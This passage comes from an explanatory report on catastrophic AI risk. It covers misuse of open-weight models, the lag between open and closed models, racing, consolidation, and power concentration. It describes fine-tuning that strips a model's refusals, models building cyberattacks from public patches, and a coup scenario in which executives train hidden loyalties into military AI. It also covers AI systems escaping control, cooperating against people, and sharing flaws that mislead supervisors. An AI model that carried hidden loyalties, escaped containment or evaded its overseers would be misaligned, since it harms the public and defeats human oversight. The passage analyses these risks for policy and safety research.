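| Twice as many groups also try | 200 | 0.14% | 90% | 0.028 |
| Defences improve as well | 200 | 0.14% | 95% | 0.014 |

Aum Shinrikyo showed that groups willing to attempt mass murder exist, but nobody knows how many would try if it became easier. Open models make this harder to find out, because a company can look for dangerous requests to its own service but can't see what people ask a downloaded model. A lack of known attempts is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones.

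Only a small part of A would count towards existential risk, since most mass-casualty attacks would leave humanity able to recover.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If an open model explains something that is already on Wikipedia, its answer may look alarming but adds little. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that any study of misuse should work through six steps:

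1. Specify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Assess how easily new defences could deal with it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six had not demonstrated any added risk, though the fears behind them could still be justified.

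In their two examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding flaws in software, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these easy to produce and hard to stop. The judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and it dates from before models could build complete attacks by themselves. Kapoor and colleagues also left AI takeover out of their analysis, and said that the framework cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

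A release's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. In the table, a release that doubles the number of attempts and makes each 1.4 times as likely to succeed adds 0.018 attacks a year if defences stay the same. If another developer would have published an equally capable model four months later, the release only brings the danger forward by those four months, and its marginal risk is 0.006 attacks in total. Every developer can use the same calculation to justify a release, and the danger still arrives. If each of ten releases makes attacks 10 percent more likely than the release before it, together they make attacks 2.6 times as likely, even though none looks alarming compared with its predecessor.

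The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because people can keep modifying the model. It recommends agreeing in advance on what should trigger a new comparison.

### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

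*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of whether AI gives dangerous help beyond what the internet offers. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

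Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It also got further through almost every stage. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

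The result is evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn a novice into a virologist, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few participants finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain materials. It provides little evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists.

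The models were mainly Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 arriving near the end. All were closed, but open models have since caught up with them. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, compared with 147 for o3. No published trial of this size has tested the much stronger models that people can download today.

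### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues acted as an attacker might and trained it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker would have strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest. It was also worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The modified model was generally better at biology than the open models of the time (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3), but by small margins. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes from these comparisons that the release would not significantly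 advance what open models could do.

The method is better than testing whether a model refuses, because it measures what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals. It may have overstated the marginal risk, since the researchers did not give the rival models the same dangerous training. But OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and it used the latest open models as the baseline. That comparison can make each release in a series look harmless. The conclusion also applies to a model that others soon overtook. By April 2026, the best open model scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, while gpt-oss-120b scored 141.

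### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Since people can retrain a model to stop refusing, developers might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents that mentioned terms associated with biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents.

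The filtered models did far worse than the others on questions about dangerous biology, scoring no better than chance in one format, but did about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted tampering, recovering little of the missing knowledge even after the researchers retrained them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

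Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped prevent this, but no combination of defences worked when retraining was combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

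The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best models of 2025 and 2026. A more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. Milder filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Filtering also suits biological dangers better than cyberattacks, because few everyday tasks require knowing how to enhance a virus, while repairing software takes much of the same skill as attacking it.

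### How far open models lag behind closed ones

If filtering and refusals fail, the remaining protection is that open models become dangerous later than closed ones. Evaluators measure this lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's current score.

Three organisations have published such figures in 2026: Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The most recent estimate comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026)

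| Published in 2026 | Source | Open model | General lag | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | – |
| May | Epoch AI | Best since January | 4 months | – |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | – | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | – |

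CAISI's July figures come from the release dates of the closed models it found comparable. Raschka's figure was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November and grew to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The estimates differ partly because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind, whereas CAISI, which included private tests, found a lag of eight months. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and likewise found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones but only 4 to 6 on public ones. The shortest estimates may therefore understate the lag. All the estimates also leave out the stronger models that labs have not released.

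### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks.

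A head start helps defenders only if fixes reach users in time. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the weakness is before users are protected. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Epoch AI researchers gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

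Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, expects systems that stop one attack to stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

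Attackers with an open model can also keep trying after an attack fails, because no developer can cut them off. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. At that rate, 22 independent attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no active defenders, though, and defenders on a real network might raise the alarm after the first few failures.

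The lag is easiest to measure in hacking, but hacking is probably not the most likely way for a small group to cause extinction. Preparing for a biological attack might mean stockpiling vaccines, screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving ventilation. Most of these measures would take longer than the lag of four to eight months in most of these estimates.

### Why the same lag can cover a larger gap

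In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind the best closed models, a shorter lag than before, "but the months are denser now". If the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months, a lag of L months means that the best closed models can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the best open models can.

Mozilla used METR's data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a ratio of 1.74. If the doubling time falls to four months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.1. If it falls to one month during a takeoff, the ratio is 21.

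A larger gap gives defenders a bigger advantage while it lasts, if they can use the closed models. But it also puts defenders who prepare late further behind. Suppose a hospital finishes preparing a month after an open model reaches the level it was preparing for. If open models improve at the same rate as closed ones, attackers' tools can by then handle tasks 13 percent longer than the hospital prepared for if the doubling time is 5.5 months, and twice as long if it is one month.

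### Theft and copying of closed models

Keeping a model closed protects people only while its weights stay secret, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that US companies can keep out a determined state's spies. Someone who steals the weights can do anything with them that they could do with openly released weights, including removing the model's refusals. The company might not know that a copy exists.

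A stolen closed model is still less dangerous than an open one, because the danger depends on who has the weights. A government that steals a model has reason to keep it secret, since sharing it would give away the advantage. The theft adds one powerful user, which affects the risks of war and of a race between states. Open release gives the model to every small group, and the misuse argument is mainly about those groups. Theft is comparable to open release only if the thief sells or publishes the weights.

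Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without breaking in. In a method called distillation, they send the model many questions through its public service and train their own model on the answers. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled". In the joint British and American assessment, K3 gained full control of the target in none of 41 hacking tasks, while the best US models averaged 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. This could be because a closed model that refuses to help with hacking gives a copier few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

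## How open release affects rivalry, safety research and loss of control

Developers that publish their work choose to give up some of their advantage, whereas distillation narrows a leading developer's advantage against its will. Publishing affects how developers race and how many others could build a dangerous system.

### Why openness might intensify racing

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) mainly considers developers that promptly publish their source code, algorithms and scientific insights. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them end up close to the front.

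A close race is dangerous because making an AI safe may take time or make it work less well. Bostrom imagines controls that take another six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A team with a year's lead could wait and still finish first, but a team with a month's lead would be overtaken by someone less careful if it waited. A leader with close rivals also couldn't stay ahead with a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

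Openness could also weaken the motive to race. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. They can rely on sharing those benefits only if the openness lasts. A lab could publish while its models are fairly harmless and stop when they become dangerous, which would avoid much of the risk. But Bostrom points out that a policy the lab can reverse is not a credible promise to share.

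### Why complete publication could end the race

Gan reaches almost the opposite conclusion for an ideal case in which every lab publishes every capability finding immediately. All the labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead.

In Gan's race model, V is how much the industry's cumulative hazard falls if every lab takes a month longer. Suppose one of three labs cuts its research enough that its own models would be delayed by a month if all findings were private.

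1. With private findings, only this lab's models arrive later. The industry's hazard falls by V/3, while the lab bears the full cost of a month's wait, r, and loses ground to its rivals.
2. With complete publication, the lab supplies only a third of the research behind the shared frontier. The same cut delays all three labs by a third of a month, and the hazard again falls by V/3.
3. The lab now waits only a third of a month longer for its own payoff, so the cost of waiting falls to r/3.
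4. Its rivals are delayed equally, so its chance of winning the prize does not change.

The lab therefore accepts the delay if V/3 is at least r/3, that is, if V ≥ r. For N labs, the comparison is:

| | Private findings | Complete publication |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the industry's hazard | V/N | V/N |
| Cost of waiting | r | r/N |
| Cost of losing ground to rivals | κ(N − 1)π/N | 0 |
| The lab accepts the delay if | V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π | V ≥ r |
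| Threshold for V in Gan's example | 8.3% | 0.25% |

Under complete publication, the condition is the same as under a common rule that slows every lab, so the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario also falls to 6 percent. Removing only the prize for speed would do less, because each lab would still bear the full loss from its own delay.

Gan's model leaves out the cost of research. A lab that paid for discoveries and gave them to its rivals might do even less research than Gan calculates. Bostrom, however, lists reasons why companies would continue doing research: copying an idea takes time, researchers like to publish, and a company can profit from things that the idea makes more valuable. He therefore finds it unclear whether a rule requiring openness would slow technical progress.

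The two conclusions differ largely because, in Bostrom's account, a developer can use everything others have published and then keep its own final step secret, whereas in Gan's ideal case it has to publish that step too. The race could therefore be worst when developers share nearly everything, because many would be almost level and a single secret would bring a large reward. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a leader takes the greatest risks when its rivals are just behind.

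### Delays, secrets and foreign rivals

Real releases fall short of Gan's ideal. If labs delay publication, each can hold a lead for as long as the delay lasts. Under Gan's formula, a lab one month ahead of two equally placed rivals has a 35 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A six-month lead raises the chance to 44 percent.

Labs may also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Regulators would find this hard to prevent, because they would have to establish that a company had no unpublished discoveries. Checking how much computing power a company uses is easier.

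Gan's model leaves out the fact that findings American labs publish also reach foreign rivals. Full publication would make it easier for China to copy American work and probably shrink the lead that gives the United States time to slow down. Sharing findings only among American labs would avoid this if the labs could keep the findings from foreign spies.

### Publishing weights is different from publishing findings

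Releasing a model's weights does not show rivals how to build the next model. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, weights do not reveal all the training data or which parts the developer filtered out. A published training method, by contrast, mainly helps rivals with enough computing power to use it. Gan's result therefore doesn't apply to companies that release weights but keep their methods and next models private.

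In *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), the engineer Jake Gold asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold thinks this would slow development. It could do so by letting competitors sell access to a company's models, reducing what the company earns from them. But the law would exempt internal models, so a company could keep its strongest model private and use it for research.

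Analysts disagree about whether open models threaten investment in stronger ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that free substitutes pose little threat as long as customers will pay for better capabilities. That argument works when open models lag behind closed ones. But under Gold's law, the best public model would be free to download, so customers would have less reason to pay its developer.

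### What safety researchers can do with weights

A researcher who has a model's weights can measure what happens inside the network, switch parts of it off, or retrain it to see which behaviour survives. Sending questions to a model only shows how it answers. A downloaded copy also stays the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw the model it hosts.

Safety researchers need a model's weights to retrain it, as O'Brien and colleagues did for *Deep Ignorance* and Wallace and colleagues did for their worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues worked for OpenAI and ran their study before the model's release, but outsiders can now repeat it. Other safety research doesn't need the weights, such as Potash's test of whether models' forecasts are consistent.

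Some safety research needs more than a model's final weights. Højmark and colleagues' study of reward-seeking in o3, for example, required versions from different stages of training. Outsiders also can't tell from the weights whether someone planted harmful material in the training data, so they may find a strange behaviour but be unable to trace its cause.

Companies can provide some of this access without a public release. Researchers from Apollo took part in the o3 study although the model is closed. A company could also let approved outsiders run experiments on its computers without letting them copy the weights. Evaluators embedded in a company can see internal data that a release of weights would not include. But the company chooses these evaluators and may redact what they report, whereas critics can study an open model without permission.

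Outside access helps people make AI more capable as well as safer. Bostrom speculates that it might help safety more, because developers can test capability more objectively and so are more likely to fool themselves about safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since they don't profit from the product. Openness about safety techniques seems "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

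Open models are most useful for studying dangers that have already spread. If a new form of deception first appears in a lab's unreleased model, outside researchers may have to wait months for an open model that shows it, while evaluators embedded in the lab could study it at once.

### Whether many AI systems would keep one another in check

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, argue that open development lowers existential risk even for AI far more capable than today's. They expect it to help alignment research, maintain a balance of power and support decentralised coordination. They also call the debate about such advanced AI highly speculative, and count the inability to withdraw an open model as a disadvantage.

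A balance of power helps prevent loss of control if other AI systems can contain one that escapes. Bostrom doubts that having many systems is enough. They might cooperate against people or interact in unexpected ways, and systems built from the same open code may share the same flaw.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten equally capable systems and each has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that puts it beyond human control.

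| | At least one escapes | Most of them escape |
|---|---|---|
| The flaws are independent | 65% | 0.015% |
| All ten share one design and its flaws | 10% | 10% |

Ten independently designed AIs, each with a 10 percent chance of escaping, are much safer than a single such AI if the rest can contain a few that escape, but much more dangerous if one escape is enough for catastrophe. Ten copies of one design are no safer than a single AI in either case. Open release makes it easier for more developers to build AI, but it also encourages them to build on the same models, so it may not produce the independent designs that could make many systems safer than one.

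### More developers and a harder pause

A pause has to include everyone who could build the dangerous system. If each developer has a 95 percent chance of keeping to it, independently of the others, the probability that all of them comply is 86 percent with three developers and 36 percent with twenty. Sharing findings increases the number of developers who could build the system, and nobody can take the findings back when the pause starts.

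Open-weight developers could also keep improving while the leading labs pause. If they were four months behind and kept up their pace, they would catch up in four months, and the pause would then have to cover them too. They might take longer, because some of their progress comes from copying closed models. A forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI*, criticises the slower of the two endings in *AI 2027* for ignoring this problem. It suggests that open models may be much riskier when the leading labs slow down.

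American restrictions alone would not end the supply of capable open models, since most of them are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should develop safer open models of its own rather than leave the field to China. Beijing could also cut off the supply. According to a Reuters report cited by Sequoia Capital, Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models but have announced no final policy.

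Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate because governments can restrict chip sales more easily than the copying of files.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, argues that a takeover by open models is less of a worry. Closed models are about six months ahead, so if companies learned to align theirs, those models could use the time to warn people and help them prepare. This depends on companies solving alignment first, which the post acknowledges nobody currently knows how to do. It also works best if the lead lasts, and a pause that applied only to closed models would let open models catch up.

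### Whether today's open models are the immediate danger

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, November 2026) makes a narrower defence of open models. Its pseudonymous author regards self-improving AI as the biggest current danger and wants governments to stop frontier development, which the author says would not require banning open models. The post argues that current open models are not intelligent enough to start improving themselves and cannot work unaided for long enough, and that smaller labs lack the computing power to use them for self-improvement research. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, and so has an interest in this conclusion.

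The evidence partly supports the argument. Labs' unreleased models are stronger than the closed models used to estimate how far open ones lag, so those estimates understate the gap. METR's assessment of Anthropic also suggests that progress inside a leading lab has sped up. But the argument concerns self-improvement by today's open models, and doesn't show that they are safe from misuse or that a frontier pause could exempt open developers for long. If better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for AI research, smaller labs could become dangerous too.

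### Whether openness spreads power

Open weights give people a model that its developer cannot take away or make more expensive. This matters because the market for closed models is concentrated. *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports that three providers account for about 88 percent of the AI that US enterprises use through programming interfaces in their products and operations. The article, written by an employee of the AI company Reflection, recommends open models as a remedy.

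A model's weights are of little use without enough computing power to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, almost ninety times the 16 gigabytes in a typical laptop. Someone who cannot afford the hardware has to rent it from a company, which can refuse or raise its prices.

Owners of more chips can also run more copies of the model. If one copy needs ten chips, a university with 1,000 chips can run 100 copies, while a company with a million can run 100,000. The university can check the company's claims about the model, but it cannot match the company's research or defend itself against all those copies.

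Bostrom expects openness to give more influence to those who already have wealth and power, as long as computing power is the main constraint. If the main constraint is one missing idea, openness helps small groups, because they can use everyone else's work and need to discover only that idea. A small group could then gain enormous power, the opposite of what supporters of openness intend.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that broad access to AI protects people, and calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same argument to cybersecurity, where he expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers.

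The comparison with lawyers assumes that everyone's AI can do roughly equal work. Meta plans to offer free access and auction additional computing power, so rich users could still buy far more AI work than others. Meta would also control the service, even if billions of people used it. Openly releasing the weights would reduce that control, but only over people who could run them elsewhere.

Meta has only partly adopted open release so far. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. It also promised to release the weights of a version of its stronger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta also has a commercial reason to favour openness. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, notes that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have not taken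 the same approach.

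## Whether consolidation makes catastrophe more or less likely

Publishing a model's weights does little to spread power if a few companies own the computers needed to run it. Consolidation means that fewer organisations control the most capable AI or the computing power it needs. Some people favour it because it could end the race between labs. Others fear that whoever controlled the only superhuman AI might never have to give up power.

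### Forms of consolidation

Consolidation can mean fewer labs, as when one company buys another or runs out of money. Computing power can also concentrate while the number of labs stays the same. If ten labs rent their chips from one cloud company, that company can cut any of them off. A government could merge its country's labs into a national project, though foreign projects would remain.

The extreme case of consolidation is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making body at the highest level, strong enough to defeat any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton might let many companies build AI under its rules, and a company with the world's only frontier model is not a singleton as long as governments can overrule it.

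Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. For three labs with 40, 35 and 25 percent of a market, the index is

40² + 35² + 25² = 3,450

If the smaller two merge, the shares become 60 and 40 percent, and the index rises to 60² + 40² = 5,200. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

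The index does not measure how hard companies compete. A market split evenly between two labs scores 5,000, and one split evenly among ten scores 1,000. But two labs that each fear the other will reach superintelligence first could race much harder than ten labs that sell nearly identical models. The score also depends on what one counts as the market.

### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates the computing power the leading labs used at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab each used perhaps half of their parent company's chips. If that means 1.9 million for DeepMind and 0.8 million for Meta's lab, the index for these five labs is about 2,300. Together, the five probably used less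 than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and products or to run smaller companies' models. If the labs' shares are calculated from the world total instead, they add only 300 to 400 points to the index.

Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these companies for their chips. Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI.

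The two labs' share could grow quickly. Epoch AI supposes that together they use 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year, while the world's total triples. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

### Why fewer projects might be safer

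If labs race because they fear one another, merging them removes that reason. In Gan's model, two racing labs are less likely to cause a catastrophe than three. A merged project could also put more computing power into safety work. Suppose labs with 40, 35 and 25 units of computing power merge. The new project could do everything the largest lab did with 40 units and devote the other 60 to safety research. But it could instead use all 100 to go faster, so the merger makes restraint easier without guaranteeing it.

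Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies built artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a single project instead of several. It argues that this would reduce racing within the West, but probably not by much. Teams inside one project can race too, and a government could use regulation to restrain separate labs. Competition can also encourage safety, because labs have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. To reduce risk, a single project would therefore have to be safer than several well-regulated labs, not just safer than unregulated ones.

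Consolidation would leave inspectors and security staff with fewer places to cover. A national project could probably use the government's best protection against spies. But its models would be a more valuable target, and foreign governments might try to steal them earlier. A large enough project could also have more employees and buildings to protect than all the labs it replaced. Forethought concludes that centralisation would be more likely to keep dangerous models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

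### Why one project might be more dangerous

Merging Western AI labs could provoke China to merge its own labs, steal more from the West, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Barnett and Scher likewise rate the risk of war as higher under a US national project than under light regulation. Even if the merger lengthened the US lead, a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically harder to pause development.

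With only one project, everyone depends on its judgement. If it adopts a flawed method of testing for deception, no other lab will be using a different method that might reveal the flaw. AI systems that check one another's work may not help if they are all copies of the same model. *Scaling sameness*, a piece from the Gradient Institute, warns that a shared flaw can make every system give the same wrong answer with high confidence, which looks like agreement to a human supervisor.

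Outside scrutiny would also fall, because few people understand frontier models well enough to expose a problem and most of them would work for the project. For example, researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, ran the tests that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Their interest in the result could have biased them, but it also gave them a reason to run the tests.

Customers would probably lose access to the best models too, because a monopoly can keep them for itself, whereas competing labs have to sell good models soon and cheaply. Forethought thinks this would leave the rest of the world much weaker relative to the project, and that the project would become closely tied to the US government. A president can pay attention to one project more easily than to five, so the project and the government would be less able to check each other.

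Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it concentrates power, though it calls the answer very uncertain and the study a rough research note. The guess depends partly on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is less than 10 percent. People who agree about a merger's effects could still disagree about whether to merge because they have different estimates of the risk from loss of control. For example, if a merger would remove a quarter of that risk but add three percentage points of risk from a permanent dictatorship, someone who puts the risk from loss of control at 8 percent would expect the merger to remove two points and add three, while someone who puts it at 40 percent would expect it to remove ten and add three.

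Some people consider the question pointless because they expect rising costs to leave only one project anyway. Forethought replies that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both profit. Governments can also work with several labs through contracts, as they do with arms manufacturers.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could free plotters from needing the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A plot could start inside a leading lab and proceed in four steps:

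1. The lab automates its research and pulls far ahead of its rivals. A few executives control what its strongest models do and who may use them.
2. These executives use thousands of copies of the unreleased models to plan, find weaknesses in military networks and work out how to win over or mislead key people.
3. They train a hidden loyalty to themselves into the models that the lab supplies to the government and the armed forces. Those models help to build their successors and can pass the loyalty on.
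4. Once the armed forces rely on these systems, the executives order them to act. They may not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out.

Competing labs create obstacles to this at each step, which a single project removes. A rival with similar models could defend the networks or detect the hidden loyalty, and an army that buys from several suppliers would have some systems that do not obey the plotters.

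But competition among AI suppliers does not stop a head of state who openly orders systems that obey only him or her, if every supplier accepts the order. Protection then has to come from law or from models that refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. The drawback of such models is that a government would have to trust them to tell a coup from a lawful order.

A reader commenting on the Forethought study adds that such a coup would also make loss of control more likely. The plotters would have to give AI systems real power, and they could not easily have people supervise those systems without exposing the plot or depending on human consent again. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power. Dictatorship and loss of control are therefore linked, and preventing one may also reduce the risk of the other.

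No one has carried out a coup like this, so the argument rests on the history of ordinary coups and on expectations about what AI will be able to do. It is most convincing in claiming that a ruler would need fewer people's consent, and less convincing about secret loyalties, because nobody knows whether a hidden loyalty would survive many generations of retraining and testing.

### Dangers from many independent actors

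Spreading power among many actors may not be safe either. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch describes several ways AI could cause human extinction without any one person or system being the cause. A "multipolar" world has several AI-enabled superpowers, rather than the single one of a "unipolar" world.

In one story, competing software companies sell tools that automate management, and companies that don't use them fall behind. Soon the most automated companies trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. Regulators cannot follow the transactions. They also struggle to show harm, because competition law is based mainly on consumer welfare and goods have never been cheaper. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for survival and cannot shut them down. Production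 eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers, and in another, banks keep up by automating themselves. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more does not depend on who gives in to it first. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Correcting one company or AI system would therefore not be enough, and people would also have to reduce the pressure on all of them.

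Merging the AI labs would not reduce that pressure, because a single lab could sell its management software to a thousand competing companies. A national project might not help much either. In the version with automated banks, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind countries without them. A world authority, or a treaty that most countries obeyed, could impose the same limits everywhere. The story therefore supports rules that bind all competitors, but not necessarily having fewer developers.

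*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why institutions might stop serving people. People influence governments and companies by voting and buying and, less obviously, by doing work that these institutions need. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output pays for labour, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. Companies make what people want largely because people earn the money to buy it. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere.

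Governments face a similar change. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies, like one that depends on oil revenue, has less reason to listen to its citizens. It could share out the wealth, but then people would depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped needing anything from them. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to show that people cannot always rely on one institution to correct another. When people get their income from the state, it matters more that the state continues to serve their interests.

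People might become richer while this happened and lose only their influence, or they might become unable to afford land and energy because AI companies outbid them. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing the revenue AI generates and limiting what AI systems may own. It presents these measures mostly as stopgaps. Each sacrifices some efficiency, so a country that adopts them on its own may fall behind countries that don't.

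This argument and Critch's story lack direct evidence. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that labour's share of US output had stayed close to 60 percent for over a century, so the decline they predict had not yet started. Both are also open to the objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* that AI progress might stall if society weakened. Critch avoids this objection only by assuming that automated companies can supply all their own needs before people lose control of them.

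A single project would not prevent gradual disempowerment either. In accounts of this risk, competition pushes people out of the economy, but a government with the only advanced AI would need its citizens even less than competing companies would need them.

### Who controls the leading labs in 2026

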